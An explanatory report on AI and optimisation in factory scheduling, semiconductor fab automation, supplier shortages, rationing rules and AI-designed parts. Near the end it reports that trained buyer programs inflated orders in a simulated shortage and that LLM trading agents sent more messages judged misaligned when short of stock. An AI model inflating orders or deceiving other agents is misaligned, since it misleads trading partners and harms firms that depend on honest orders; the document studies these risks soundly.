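A language model can choose the next job without special training. *DynaSchedBench* (2026) compared ten models with 24 combinations of fixed rules, using a percentage measure of finishing time where lower is better. The models scored between 1.01% and 1.93%, while the best combination scored 1.11% and the median one 1.94%. Only Qwen3-8B beat the best combination, by less than its margin of error. Most of the ten were small or cheap models, so stronger ones might do better. The main benefit of using a model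 may be avoiding bad rules, since the worst combination scored 51.52%. A factory could also avoid them by testing the 24 combinations once on its own past data.

### Programs that search for a whole schedule

A solver is a program that searches for the best schedule under constraints a person has written. In integer programming, the person turns choices into yes-or-no variables, such as whether A goes before B on the lathe. Constraint programming gives each step a range of start times and removes the times that can't work. If all three jobs in the example must be done by hour 9, cutting B can't start after hour 4, because B needs five hours in total. Solvers also calculate a lower bound, a finishing time that no schedule can beat, so a planner knows how much a schedule could still improve.

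Solvers have trouble with very large problems, and many benchmarks are fairly small. The widely used Taillard set ranges from 15 jobs on 15 machines to 100 jobs on 20, according to *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025). Albrecht, Frazzon and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-written heuristics versus commercial solvers on unsolved job-shop benchmark instances*, looked at a problem with 100 jobs on 1,000 machines, or 100,000 steps. In published ten-minute runs on a laptop, the integer programming solver CPLEX found no schedule. Constraint programming solvers did find schedules, which were 6.1% longer than the lower bound for the open-source CP-SAT and 4.5% longer for IBM's CP Optimizer.

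How a person formulates a scheduling problem can matter as much as computing power. For example, some machines in semiconductor plants process similar jobs in batches. The thesis *Scheduling in Semiconductor Manufacturing* describes a new constraint programming model for scheduling these machines that works directly with sequences of similar jobs. On nearly 4,000 test problems with up to 500 jobs, the model found solutions up to 25% better than earlier models.

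### Language models that write the scheduling program

Few factories employ someone who can write such a model, so researchers have tried to have AI agents translate a plain description into one. *Agentic AI-Assisted Modeling for Production Scheduling* (2026) found that agents formulated classical problems reliably, but their accuracy fell to 44.4% and 14.8% on two complex problems about moving goods inside a plant. The agents had only one attempt and couldn't repair their code after running it, so they would probably do better in practice. It is harder to solve the problem that a factory has no correct answer to compare the result with. If an agent leaves out the hour of cleaning between blue and white paint, the solver will return a schedule that looks excellent but that the paint shop can't follow.

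An agent can also write the search program itself. Albrecht's team gave the 100,000-step problem to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, without access to any commercial solver. In the best session, the agent first wrote four programs that tried to shorten a schedule directly, with almost no success. After 42 minutes it switched to setting a target finishing time. It gave each step a range of start times that would meet the target, then shifted steps within those ranges until no two overlapped on the same machine. Whenever this worked, it lowered the target. The session took 102 minutes, cost about $10 and produced a schedule 0.9% above the lower bound.

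Albrecht and colleagues then ran the agent's program on this problem and nine similar ones, for 30 minutes each on 16 processor cores. Its results were 0.0 to 1.6% above the lower bound, compared with 2.6 to 5.3% for CP Optimizer and 2.4 to 4.2% for Hexaly, another commercial solver, with the same time and computer. On 60 problems in which a step can run on more than one machine, a second agent-written program averaged 0.60% above the best known schedules after two minutes, compared with 1.42% for CP Optimizer. Separate checking programs verified every schedule.

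These results depend on the choice of problems. The researchers picked benchmarks on which commercial solvers were often far from the lower bound, and ran those solvers with default settings. The machines in the 100,000-step problem are idle about 90% of the time, a regularity that the agent exploited and that a real factory may not have. A third agent-written program, for factories where two vehicles carry parts between machines, improved on the best valid published results in seven of ten problems where the vehicles were the bottleneck. Where the machines were the bottleneck, a published method based on CP Optimizer did better on 20 of 21 problems and tied on the other. Results also varied considerably between sessions, and one of the 16 sessions on the large problem produced no schedule.

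Factory staff can read the source code of such a program but may not understand it. *Discovering Heuristics with Large Language Models (LLMs) for Mixed-Integer Programs* (2025) used a language model to improve rules for scheduling a single machine, and reports that their logic became harder to interpret with each addition. A planner could confirm that the resulting schedule is valid but be unable to tell a customer why their job is last.

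### When to replan

These tests measure how good a new schedule is, but not the disruption of switching to it after people in a factory have started to act on the old one.

A firm can replan at fixed intervals, such as every night, or after an event such as a breakdown, an urgent order or a late delivery. Many firms do both. Replanning too rarely leaves the factory following an outdated schedule, but replanning too often keeps changing the schedule, because many schedules are almost equally good and a tiny change in conditions can make a different one the best.

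The three-job example shows this. Suppose the steel for B arrives 55 minutes late. Waiting for it and keeping the order B, A, C takes 9 hours 55 minutes, while switching to A, B, C takes 10 hours, so the software keeps the old order. If the steel is 65 minutes late, the old order takes 10 hours 5 minutes, so the software switches to A, B, C. Ten more minutes of delay change which job goes first, and the switch saves five minutes. If an operator has already set up the cutting machine for B, the switch probably loses time.

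Schedule changes spread through the bill of materials. If a new schedule moves 100 pumps forward by a week, the factory needs their bearings, shafts and steel a week earlier too. The dates for ordering some of these may already have passed. If a buyer pays for fast delivery of the bearings and the next plan moves the pumps back again, the bearings will sit on a shelf. Planners call this behaviour nervousness.

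The usual remedy is a frozen period, a span of time starting now in which the software may not change the schedule. With the first few hours frozen, B stays first, and the delay of 65 minutes makes the schedule five minutes longer than the best order would. But if the steel is five hours late, the old order takes 14 hours, while A, B, C would take 11. Firms therefore usually let a person override the freeze for serious events. They can also add a penalty to the solver's objective for each schedule change, so that the solver moves a job only when the gain is worth the disruption. The frozen period should roughly match the time that people and suppliers need to prepare, which may be one shift for a lathe and several weeks for castings.

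### Software in charge of a semiconductor plant

Semiconductor plants, or fabs, have some of the strongest reasons to automate scheduling. Their machines are expensive, and wafers return to the same machines repeatedly as their layers build up. Semiconductor Engineering's *Using ML For Improved Fab Scheduling* explains that nobody can accurately predict a single wafer's route or how long it will take. Fabs have therefore typically relied on dispatching rules and on people making decisions in real time.

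Seagate's Springtown fab in Northern Ireland, which makes about a quarter of the world's recording heads for hard disks, has documented its move to automated scheduling unusually well. The software comes from Flexciton, a London company. Fortune (2021) reported a 10% improvement in efficiency in a first trial, and by then the software was scheduling about 60% of the fab's machines.

*Fab-Wide Scheduling of Semiconductor Plants* (Konstantelos, Wiebe and colleagues, 2022) describes the next step, a system that went into continuous operation in June 2022. Every five minutes the software receives the state of the fab. One program looks ahead across the whole plant and sets priorities, which other programs use to schedule each group of machines. In one case, a wafer was due on a machine at about 8pm, but the machine for its next step was under maintenance until the following day. The software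 delayed the wafer by four hours and used the slot for others that could move on. Constant replanning probably does less harm here than it would at the pump maker, since a wafer waiting on a rack needs little preparation.

The average time a wafer takes to get through the plant, weighted by priority, was 9.8% shorter than under first in, first out, but only 1.15% shorter than under a set of good custom rules. Both figures come from calculations on 12-hour snapshots of the fab, which Konstantelos and colleagues argue miss benefits that build up over time. Staff also stepped in less often. They had been adding or removing temporary rules by hand, sometimes hundreds a day, for instance to hold wafers back from a bottleneck. In the final weeks of the data, they made fewer than 150 of these changes a week. The paper calls this a decrease of "over 300%", which is impossible and presumably means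 that the old number was several times higher.

Seagate then automated its production plan, which looks two to four weeks ahead. Wallace and Potter (2025), in *Autonomous production planning with Flex Planner & Spotlight*, state that software has made all planning decisions at Springtown since the end of November 2024, and that wafers get through the plant at least 8% faster. Their slides list planning when to start new wafers as still to be deployed, so "all" seems too strong. The other results are inconsistent, with the number of wafer lots more than a week behind plan falling by 10% on one slide and by 70% on another. Wallace works for Seagate and Potter runs Flexciton, and they had no second fab for comparison. However, the amount of work in the plant rose by about 16% over the five months they studied, which would normally slow wafers down.

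Managers at Springtown still set the objectives. The software now sets the order of work, which technicians used to decide. For maintenance, it only recommends which jobs to move. *Deployment of a Novel Production Planning and Prescriptive Analytics Solution* (Steele, Elaoud and colleagues, 2024) describes a broader aim of making decisions autonomous at every level, from supply chain planning to individual machines.

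Some results that vendors present alongside live deployments come from simulation. Flexciton (2022) reported 29% fewer violations of the time limits between steps for the chipmaker Renesas, but in a simulation of the plant. Gains at one group of machines also may not speed up the whole factory. If a pump maker speeds up its lathe but the paint booth is the bottleneck, parts just wait longer to be painted. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) cites 3 to 5% higher equipment throughput from AI in selected uses, but notes that this does not necessarily mean any particular chip will be delivered sooner.

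There is less evidence from other industries. Schneider Electric's factory in the Putuo district of Shanghai schedules production with machine learning and operations research algorithms, according to Shanghai Putuo Media Center's *Schneider Electric Putuo factory boosts efficiency by 82% with AI-human collaboration* (2026). The 82% gain in the title covers a programme of changes, so it doesn't measure the effect of scheduling alone.

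### Factories that run with the lights out

A "lights-out" factory can run for hours or days with nobody on site. FANUC (2021), a Japanese robot maker, says its Fuji factory began unattended machining at night in 1980. Machine Design's *Barely There* (2023) repeats an estimate that FANUC's robots build 50 robots a day and can run untended for up to 30 days. That estimate seems to be about twenty years old, since VnExpress' *No lights, no workers* attributes almost the same figures to a 2003 CNN Money report on the factory. According to IFR, the robotics industry's federation, FANUC has since reached about 8,000 robots a month, more than five times the old rate, so the 30-day figure may also be out of date.

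Claims about Xiaomi's phone factory in Changping, Beijing, are even harder to reconcile. BGR's *Xiaomi's Dark Robot Factory Can Make A Phone Every Second Without People* describes a plant with no human workers on site. Xiaomi's founder, Lei Jun, claimed only that "100% of the key processes are automated", as quoted in New Atlas. SlashGear's *How Xiaomi's Dark Factory Robots Can Pump Out A Phone* puts automation at 81% across the whole line and notes that people still supervise and maintain it. Ten million phones a year works out at one every 3.15 seconds, not the one a second in BGR's title.

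The tasks that still need people are easier to see in smaller factories. Athena 3D, a printing company in Arizona, ran up to 16 printers, each of which stopped after a job until someone changed the print bed. A robot arm now swaps the beds overnight, and the next job starts automatically. The company reports making twice as many parts, and its technicians have moved to quality control, maintenance and process management.

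Fabco-Air, a Florida maker of pneumatic valves and actuators, has run lathes unattended at night and on weekends for about two decades. Operators set up each machine during the day and test that it makes good parts. Overnight, feeders supply metal bars, robots collect the parts, and cameras measure them. If a tool breaks, the system can stop the machine or set the bad parts aside.

Siemens, which sells factory software, considers lights-out production easiest for a standard product on a fixed schedule. Fabco-Air's success with many different parts in small numbers suggests that variety is manageable if people do the set-ups. Relying on people for set-ups also affects the order in which jobs should run. If the operator leaves at 5pm, a ten-hour job that starts at 4:30 keeps a lathe busy most of the night, but a one-hour job leaves it idle from 5:30. A good schedule for such a shop puts short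 jobs in the day and long, reliable ones last, even if a different sequence would finish sooner with people present all night.

A specialist quoted in the trade magazine Assembly says that some manufacturers run their third shift without people, but that removing the last 30% of operators is inherently costly. Those operators mostly handle what the machines can't. At Fabco-Air, a fault at night used to trigger an automatic phone call, and someone had to drive in. Operators now check a dashboard on their phones first, and they stay at home if the machine had only enough metal left for two more hours anyway.

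## What planning systems do when a supplier falls short

A factory can't follow its schedule if the parts don't arrive. Suppose the pump maker also sells two pumps with electronic controls and has ordered 1,600 control chips, enough for the next four weeks. The supplier ships 1,000 and promises the other 600 in two weeks. The firm has to work out which customers the shortage affects and how long it can keep building these pumps, then divide the chips it has and look for more.

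### Tracing the gap to customers

The simplest way for a planning system to detect a shortfall is to compare records. For example, the supplier's electronic shipping notice may list 1,000 chips against an order for 1,600, or the due date may pass with no delivery recorded. These checks detect the problem only after the supplier has failed. Earlier warnings, such as a news report of a factory fire, seldom reach the database. *Flowr* (2026), a paper on automating supermarket supply chains, describes another team's system of seven AI agents that look for such warnings, trace them through several tiers of suppliers and recommend a response. That system reportedly detects disruptions accurately and saves analysts a lot of time, but a person still has to act on its recommendations.

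The next step is to find out who needs the missing chips. Material requirements planning adds up every need for a part, so the total of 1,600 doesn't show where it came from. Pegging is the record that links each need to the customer order or forecast behind it. A planner can follow the links from the chip to the control board, from the board to the pump, and from the pump to the customer:

| Pump | Chips per pump | Pumps wanted | Chips needed |
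|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 500 | 1,000 |
| B | 1 | 600 | 600 |

One level further up, the links might show that 300 of the A pumps belong to a signed order from a water utility and 200 to a forecast. The firm can postpone the forecast pumps without breaking a promise.

The chips are identical, though, so any chip can go to any customer. The software assigns the 1,000 chips to pumps by a rule, often earliest due date first. If the A pumps are due first, the screen will show all of them on time and all 600 B pumps late. A planner could easily assume that the shortage alone determined which customers would be late, when a different rule would have delayed different ones.

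### How long the stock lasts

The firm uses 400 chips a week, so 1,000 will last two and a half weeks. If the rest arrive in two weeks, as promised, no customer has to wait. If they take four weeks, the firm will be 600 chips short.

David Simchi-Levi, an operations researcher then at MIT, built a method that compares time-to-survive with time-to-recover. Time-to-survive is the longest a supply chain can keep meeting demand after one of its sites fails. Time-to-recover is how long it takes to fully restore that site's function. The trade publication SCDigest notes that this can happen at another site, for example if another plant adds a second shift to make up the volume. If time-to-survive is longer than time-to-recover, the company loses no sales from the failure.

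*Identifying Risks and Mitigating Disruptions in the Automotive Supply Chain* (Simchi-Levi, Schmidt and colleagues, 2015) describes a three-year project that applied the method at Ford. Ford had more than 50 plants, about 4,400 direct supplier sites, and up to ten tiers of suppliers between itself and its raw materials. It knew much less about the lower tiers than about its direct suppliers, because suppliers don't like to reveal whom they buy from. In 2011, floods in Thailand hit a supplier to one of Ford's suppliers, and Ford had to stop worldwide production of one of its most profitable product lines. Managers estimated that a traditional risk analysis of every direct supplier site would take two or three years, by which time it would be obsolete.

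The Ford model calculates the loss each site's failure would cause, regardless of how likely that failure is. It removes one site for the length of its recovery time and calculates Ford's best response, which may mean reallocating stock, redirecting supplies or idling some plants. It records the remaining loss, then restores the site and removes the next. Of 4,534 sites, 2,773 would have caused no loss if they had failed, and 408 would have caused a very large one. (The paper elsewhere reports 2,600 sites whose failure would reduce production, which doesn't match these numbers and may come from a different run.) Real losses would probably be higher, since the model assumes that Ford responds as well as possible.

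MIT News' *Companies use MIT research to identify and respond to supply chain risks* quotes Simchi-Levi as saying that the biggest risks tended to come from tiny suppliers of parts that cost about 10 cents. Ford can't sell a car that lacks a 10-cent part, but its buyers had little reason to monitor the firm that made it. He also said the data didn't support the common belief that moving suppliers closer to the customer makes a supply chain more resilient.

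The recovery times came from past experience and from surveys of buyers and suppliers. Suppliers tend to give optimistic estimates because they know that a manufacturer won't accept a long recovery time, according to The Conference Board's *Find the Weak Link in Your Supply Chain*, a repost of a 2015 article by Simchi-Levi. Ford can calculate the time-to-survive without asking them, from its own stock, bills of materials and alternative sources. At some sites it was a few days, so Ford needs a careful estimate of the recovery time. At others it was more than 50 weeks, so a 30% error in the supplier's answer hardly matters, and Ford may be holding more stock than it needs.

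Ford's procurement staff have used the system to inform their own decisions. When a site's risk rises above a set level, the software alerts procurement managers, who look into the cause. Schneider Electric, which makes electrical equipment, has used the same two measures to decide where to add stock and where to develop a second supplier. In *Disruption Risk Mitigation in Supply Chains*, Gao, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2019) later described the original approach as a simplification that assumes fixed recovery times and at most one failed site at a time. A flood can close a dozen suppliers in the same valley, so they proposed a version that includes the probabilities of different disruptions.

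### Dividing the chips

Suppose the pump maker gets no more chips during the four weeks. Pump A earns $50 and uses two chips, while pump B earns $30 and uses one. B is therefore the better use of scarce chips because it earns $30 per chip and A earns $25, even though A earns more per pump.

| How the firm divides 1,000 chips | A pumps | B pumps | Profit | Profit with a $20 penalty for each undelivered A |
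|---|---|---|---|---|
| B first | 200 | 600 | $28,000 | $22,000 |
| Equal proportions (62.5% of each) | 312.5 | 375 | $26,875 | $23,125 |
| A first | 500 | 0 | $25,000 | $25,000 |

The last column shows the results if the contracts for pump A include a $20 penalty for each pump the firm fails to deliver. Delivering an A pump is then worth $70, or $35 a chip, and the choice that was best without the penalty becomes the worst. Any penalty above $10 puts A ahead of B.

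If the penalty hasn't been entered in the software, it will serve B first and report a profit of $28,000. The firm will earn only $22,000, which is $3,000 less than it could have. Checking the arithmetic wouldn't catch the mistake, because the calculation is correct for the data entered. Penalties are often in contracts that aren't entered in any planning system, and the cost of annoying an important customer may not be recorded anywhere. An AI agent could read the contracts and enter the penalties before a solver divides the chips.

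The plan also depends on the objective. Ford's model can minimise lost units of production, lost sales or lost profit margin. A pump maker that minimised lost units would serve B first with or without the penalty, because that produces 800 pumps instead of 500.

The firm also has to decide when to start rationing, since it doesn't know whether the 600 chips will arrive in two weeks. Suppose orders for both pumps are spread evenly over the four weeks and there is no penalty. The firm could build at the normal rate for two weeks and switch to B only if the delivery fails. It would then end up with 250 A pumps and 500 B pumps, for a profit of $27,500, which is $500 less than if it had rationed from the start. If it rations from the start and the chips arrive on time, it will have built 150 too few A pumps by then, and it could lose $7,500 if those customers won't wait. Building at the normal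 rate is the better choice unless the firm is about 94% sure that the delivery will be late.

Replanning also increases earnings in this example. A firm that kept building both pumps until it ran out of chips would earn $26,875, which is $625 less than it earns by switching after two weeks. In larger networks, it is harder to choose the initial plan. Simchi-Levi and his colleagues found that the best plan for one recovery time can be a poor one for another. They wrote an algorithm that looks for a plan that does at least as well as every other plan for any recovery time. If no such plan exists, the algorithm picks one that no other plan beats for every recovery time.

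### Finding more chips

The allocation also determines how much an extra chip is worth. When the firm serves B first, any additional chips go into A pumps and earn $25 each. The firm can therefore pay a broker up to $25 per chip above the normal price, or spend up to $15,000 on getting all 600 missing chips in time. Solvers usually calculate the value of an extra chip along with the plan, so a planning system can compare it with a quote for air freight.

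Paying for faster delivery only works if the chips exist somewhere. If they don't, the firm can look for a substitute. A bill of materials can list approved alternatives for a part, and the software can switch to one immediately if it is in stock. But if another product needs the same alternative, the switch just moves the shortage to that product. The firm can also reschedule, perhaps by building the pumps without their control boards and adding the boards later. This keeps the factory busy but fills the yard with pumps the firm can't sell yet.

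Ordering from a second supplier is an obvious remedy, but many firms may try it at once. Simchi-Levi and colleagues point out that a supplier that has failed one customer has probably failed others, who then all turn to the same backup. Gieger and Metzger (2026), in *How using autonomous AI in supply chains can build economic resilience*, add that organisations with similar data and optimisation software could make the crowding worse. Metzger works for the software vendor SAP, so he has no commercial reason to exaggerate this risk.

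Software can also do much less without human approval during a shortage. The $5,000 guardrail from the earlier example would hold up a $15,000 payment for express delivery until a person approved it, which could delay the parts by a day when the firm urgently needs them. But if the program could spend $15,000 whenever it detected a shortage, a supplier might invent one to get the money.

### Orders for more than the buyer needs

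The chip supplier must also divide too few chips among its customers. Suppose it has 600 units and two buyers who need 400 each. If it rations in proportion to orders and both buyers order what they need, each gets 300. But if one buyer raises its order to 800, it gets 400 and the other gets 200. Ordering extra in expectation of a cut is called shortage gaming. If both buyers do it, they are back to 300 each, and the supplier has orders for 1,600 units when the buyers need only 800. A supplier that expands its factory to meet those orders may lose half of them when the shortage ends.

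Some evidence suggests that automated buyers learn to order more than they need when supply is short. Evans and Ganesh (2024), in *Learning and Calibrating Heterogeneous Bounded Rational Market Behaviour with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a supplier with 90 units and two retailers that needed 50 each and could order up to 100. Programs trained with a standard reinforcement learning method ordered the maximum of 100, which is the game's Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither retailer could do better by changing only its own order. Students who had played the same game in an earlier experiment most often ordered between 60 and 80. The programs gained nothing from ordering more, because each retailer gets 45 units whether both order 100 or both order 50.

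Inflating orders costs retailers little in this game, because a missing unit costs 5 and an unwanted one only 2, there are no cancellation fees, and suppliers don't remember who lied. Evans and Ganesh also trained their programs for this one game, whereas a firm's planning system normally orders what its formula calculates. The result therefore shows what an optimising buyer would learn under these rules, but it doesn't show how many real systems behave this way.

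Software can also inflate orders without taking rivals into account. Many planning systems can adjust an order for the share of units that usually arrive in usable condition. Suppose both buyers' systems update this share automatically. After the first round, each has received 300 of the 400 units it ordered, or 75%, so each orders 400 ÷ 0.75 = 533 next time. The supplier still has only 600 units, so each buyer gets 300 again. The share falls to 56% and the next order rises to 711, then 948, but each buyer still receives 300 units every time. A person looking at just one of these orders would see a reasonable correction for an unreliable supplier.

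An ordering policy trained on replays of past demand, like Amazon's, might not account for the problem. During rationing, each buyer's delivery depends on what the others order, and a replay of past demand can't show how they would have responded. *ShortageSim* (2025), a simulation of US drug shortages built for testing policies, reproduces hoarding by buyers, which suggests that a simulator can include such responses if its designers model the other buyers.

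Inflated orders can harm firms that have nothing to do with the shortage. Sanabria (2026), in *Supply Chain Networks*, analyses a mathematical model in which each firm splits its purchases among suppliers in fixed shares. Suppose a buyer needs 400 units and orders 200 from supplier X, which is short, and 200 from supplier Y, which isn't. Y can make 700 units, and its other customers want 400, so it can fill every order. If the buyer doubles its total order to get more from X, its order to Y also doubles, and Y now has orders for 800 units and must ration everyone. In Sanabria's model, total deliveries never fall when this happens, but some go to different firms. Fixed shares are a strong assumption, since a sensible buyer would inflate only the order to X. The assumption fits software that divides every order by preset percentages better than it fits a person.

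A supplier can remove much of the temptation by changing how it rations. Mustafa Çagri Gürbüz, a professor at the Spanish logistics institute ZLC, compares three rules. The proportional rule is the one above. The linear rule cuts each order by the same number of units. The uniform rule makes the shares as equal as possible but gives nobody more than they ordered. With 100 units to divide between two retailers, the results are:

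| Orders | Proportional | Linear | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 and 60 | 57 and 43 | 60 and 40 | 50 and 50 |
| 80 and 40 | 67 and 33 | 70 and 30 | 60 and 40 |

Under the uniform rule, the two buyers who need 400 each get 300 whether they order 400 or 800, so they have no reason to exaggerate. *An Equilibrium Analysis of Linear, Proportional and Uniform Allocation of Scarce Capacity* (Lariviere and Cachon, 1999) showed that the game under this rule always has exactly one equilibrium, in which retailers order what they want. Under the other two rules there may be no equilibrium, and a buyer can then justify ordering any amount above its needs. The programs in the retailer game stopped at 100 because that was the game's limit.

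People don't follow the theory closely. In laboratory experiments by Gürbüz and two colleagues, retailers ordered their true demand 45% of the time under the uniform rule and less than 10% of the time under the others. Many seem to have manipulated their orders whenever they feared a shortage, even when doing so couldn't help them. Software that optimises might respond better than people do to the uniform rule, for the same reason it responded worse to the proportional one.

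The uniform rule also has drawbacks. *Capacity Choice and Allocation*, also a theoretical analysis, found that no rule that makes buyers tell the truth also maximises their total profit. For example, the uniform rule may give a small buyer everything it asks for while a larger one, which would earn more from each unit, goes short. The rule also works less well when buyers compete with each other, because a buyer that gains when its rival runs out may want to order units it doesn't need. A firm could also claim two equal shares by ordering through two subsidiaries, which takes little effort when software places the orders. A supplier could discourage exaggerated orders by charging a deposit that buyers lose if they cancel, but honest buyers would have to pay it too.

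### AI agents in simulated shortages

Tests of AI agents in supply chains have mostly examined ordinary ordering rather than supplier failures. In *Agentic LLMs in the Supply Chain* (Jannelli, Schöpf and colleagues, 2024), agents using two versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 ran a simulated chain of three firms. Final customers ordered between 0 and 20 units at a time, with occasional jumps. In the most elaborate set-up, each agent negotiated with its neighbours for three rounds before ordering, and a forecasting tool gave each side a starting figure.

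Working alone and without the forecasting tool, an agent using the smaller model did worse than a traditional reorder-point rule. Sharing information with neighbours cut its costs by about 93%. When the agents could also negotiate, those using either model beat the forecasting tool alone. The larger model wasn't consistently better than the smaller one, perhaps because the researchers had tuned their instructions to the smaller one. The researchers concluded that a person still has to supervise the decisions.

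Every firm in this simulation could eventually get what it ordered, so the agents never had to divide a shortage. They might have divided one badly, because unless told otherwise they mostly settled on the average of the two opening figures. This rewards a buyer who needs 400 units but opens by asking for 800, and it ignores which customer's order is worth more.

*CASCADE* (2026) tests the loss of a supplier by representing the firms in a network as agents, removing one supplier at a time from a working plan, and having the agents exchange messages to find a new plan. The remaining firms can exceed their normal capacity by up to 30%, with each extra unit costing 50% more. Both the agents and a central planner could find a workable plan in 73 of 84 cases. The later analysis leaves out the other 11, which is reasonable for comparing two ways of coordinating. But a manager would probably care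 most about those 11, and averaging over only the 73 makes recovery look easier than it was.

In *From Topology to Trajectory*, Luo (2026) tests a planner for the semiconductor industry under export bans and material shortages. The planner simulates possible actions in a learned model of the supply chain before choosing one. Luo reports an average reward 250% higher than that of the best alternative based on a language model. The reward is a score in Luo's own simulator, so it can't be converted into chips delivered or sales saved. The percentage could also be large because the alternative scored very low, and Luo describes conventional language-model planners as often unable to act in such scenarios. *SupChain-Bench* (2026) covers knowledge of the field and more routine work, such as cancelling orders and arranging transport.

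Language-model agents might also order too much when stock runs low. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) found that they give too little weight to goods they have already ordered, as people do in similar experiments. In the pump maker's case, an agent that counted only half of the 600 late chips would order 300 too many, and might do so again the following week. A formula based on the inventory position avoids this error because it includes all goods on order.

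AI agents may also be less honest with one another when they are short of stock, but this is not a firm finding because it depends too much on which AI model judges their messages. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), agents trade with one another while a separate model judges what they write. When an agent's stock was in the lowest quarter for that run, the odds that it sent a message the judge labelled as misaligned (roughly, misconduct towards another agent) were 58% higher. With either of two replacement judges, the increase fell to between 31% and 36% and was no longer statistically significant. Counting only the labels on which all three judges agreed reduced it to 10%.

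None of these tests gives much support for leaving a serious shortage to AI agents. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* presents an optimistic view of agents in daily ordering, but it lists "navigating major disruptions" among the jobs that human managers would have more time for.

### What faster replanning cannot fix

Gieger and Metzger write that software can now detect a disruption, choose a response and carry it out in minutes instead of days. They give no measurements, but the claim is plausible when a delivery is late and another warehouse has the part. The gain is much smaller when the firm has to find a new source. Suppose a replacement chip requires a new circuit board, new control software and safety tests, which together take 40 weeks. If choosing the chip used to take a week and planning software now does it in five minutes, the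 whole change takes 40 weeks instead of 41.

Predicting a shortage doesn't supply the missing parts. In February 2020, Simchi-Levi and a colleague used the time-to-survive and time-to-recover measures to estimate when factories would run out of parts because of the coronavirus outbreak. They predicted that the effect would peak in mid-March, when thousands of firms in the United States and Europe would cut or stop production. Purdue University's *Predicting the Path to Supply-Chain Recovery* (2026) cites news reports of shutdowns in the week of 16 March as confirmation. That evidence is weaker than it seems, since many factories closed that week because of infections and falling demand rather than missing parts. Even a perfect forecast would have left most firms with a few weeks' notice and no other supplier.

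The chip shortage that began in late 2020 shows the problem on a larger scale. Carmakers had cut their chip orders that spring, when sales collapsed, and chipmakers sold the capacity to makers of computers and other electronics. When car sales recovered sooner than expected, the carmakers had to wait for capacity. Better planning could have helped at the start, because a firm that compared its stock with the time needed to restart supply would have been slower to cancel. Once the plants were full, a carmaker's software could only allocate the available chips among its models. A chip takes months to make, even in a plant with free machines, and a new plant takes years to build. Carmakers couldn't quickly switch suppliers either, because car chips must pass long reliability tests, and another manufacturer's version may not fit the same circuit.

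Toyota had prepared better than most. After the 2011 earthquake in Japan, it announced a programme to reduce recovery times throughout its supply chain to two weeks, SCDigest reported. It also had suppliers hold several months' worth of chips. It kept its factories running longer than many rivals, but in September 2021 it too cut planned global production by about 40%. The chip stock gave Toyota a time-to-survive of only months in a shortage that lasted years.

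Memory is short in 2026 because the three companies that make most of the world's working memory for computers (Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron) have moved production towards the high-bandwidth memory that AI data centres use. Micron has said that this kind needs about three times as much silicon wafer for the same amount of storage. A plant that moves 30 of every 100 wafers from ordinary to high-bandwidth memory therefore loses 30 units of ordinary memory and gains only about 10 of high-bandwidth memory. A phone maker with excellent planning software can order earlier, pay more or design a phone with less memory. Ordering earlier or paying more may get it a larger share, but leaves less for other buyers until the memory makers add capacity.

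## How AI-designed components change what factories make and buy

A firm that can't buy a part can sometimes change the product so that it no longer needs that part. Engineers have always done this, but slowly. AI systems can now design some kinds of parts in hours or days, and each new design that reaches the factory changes the bill of materials and therefore what the firm buys.

### From a requirement to a part number

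Suppose the pump maker wants a lighter bracket to hold the motor. An engineer specifies that the bracket must carry 1,000 newtons (the weight of about 100 kg), fit four existing bolt holes and leave room for a cable. Software generates shapes that fit, and a simulation calculates how far each one bends and where it might crack. Another check rejects shapes the factory can't make, such as one with a hollow that no cutting tool can reach.

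The firm then makes a prototype bracket and tests it under load. If the bracket holds, an engineer releases the design, which gives it a part number and a place in the bill of materials. Production provides data for the next design. For example, if one bracket in 25 warps at a thin rib, the designer can require thicker ribs next time.

NASA has used much of this approach for what its research engineer Ryan McClelland calls evolved structures, mostly metal brackets and mounts for scientific instruments. According to NASA, a specialist starts with the mission's requirements and draws the surfaces where the part meets the spacecraft, along with any bolts and fittings. Commercial software then generates the shape in between. People therefore still decide what the part is for and what it must connect to.

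AI design cut the development time of parts from months to days, according to McClelland (2022). *Generative Design and Digital Manufacturing* (McClelland, 2023) puts the time from requirements to a part ready for fabrication at one to two days. In Dezeen's *NASA uses AI to design hardware*, McClelland says human designers complete an iteration every week or two, while the software completes about one a minute. His NASA manual, *Evolved Structures Guide for GSFC Applications*, is a little more cautious, stating that an experienced user can design and simulate a part in as little as a day if the part is simple and the requirements are known.

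Dezeen also reports that the parts weigh two-thirds less than human designs. This is consistent with the two- to fourfold reduction in mass that the printer maker 3D Systems claims for parts of EXCITE, a NASA telescope. Weight matters greatly on a spacecraft because every gram saved can go to instruments. A pump on a concrete floor gains much less from a lighter bracket, so NASA's results are little help in estimating how much the pump maker would save.

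AI-designed parts can be machined as well as 3D printed. NASA made versions of the EXCITE bracket both ways, and McClelland considers computer-controlled machining currently the best method for most aerospace parts, according to Digital Engineering's *DE Design & Simulation Summit Preview of Generative Design and 3D Printing*. This helps buyers because many workshops can machine a bracket.

### What a release changes in the plan

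Planners call replacing one part with another an engineering change. Suppose the old bracket costs $12 and the new one costs $9. The pump maker builds 100 pumps a week and has 600 old brackets in stock, plus 200 on order that it can't cancel.

If the planning system switches at once, the firm scraps 800 old brackets and pays $7,200 for new ones to build the next 800 pumps. If the system uses up the old brackets first, the firm saves the $7,200 and switches after eight weeks. The $3 price difference is irrelevant because the firm has to pay for the old brackets either way. An immediate switch makes sense only if the new bracket adds more than $9 of value to each pump, for instance because the old one sometimes cracks.

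The planning system also needs a date for switching to the new brackets. With a lead time of five weeks, the firm has to order them at the start of week 4 to have them at the start of week 9. But if sales rise to 120 pumps a week, the old brackets run out during week 7. Production would then stop if the switch date were fixed, so the software should recalculate the date whenever the production schedule changes. Parts that depend on each other must also switch together. If the new bracket needs shorter bolts, a mistake in one date leaves the factory with new brackets and old bolts.

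The old bracket stays in the records, since plumbers will need it for years to repair pumps that the firm has already sold. The new bracket has no history, so the firm doesn't know how often the supplier will be late, how many brackets will fail inspection or how many spares customers will want. An ordering policy trained on past data, like Amazon's, has none for this part. The supplier may be new too, in which case someone has to inspect its first batch before the planning system can order from it.

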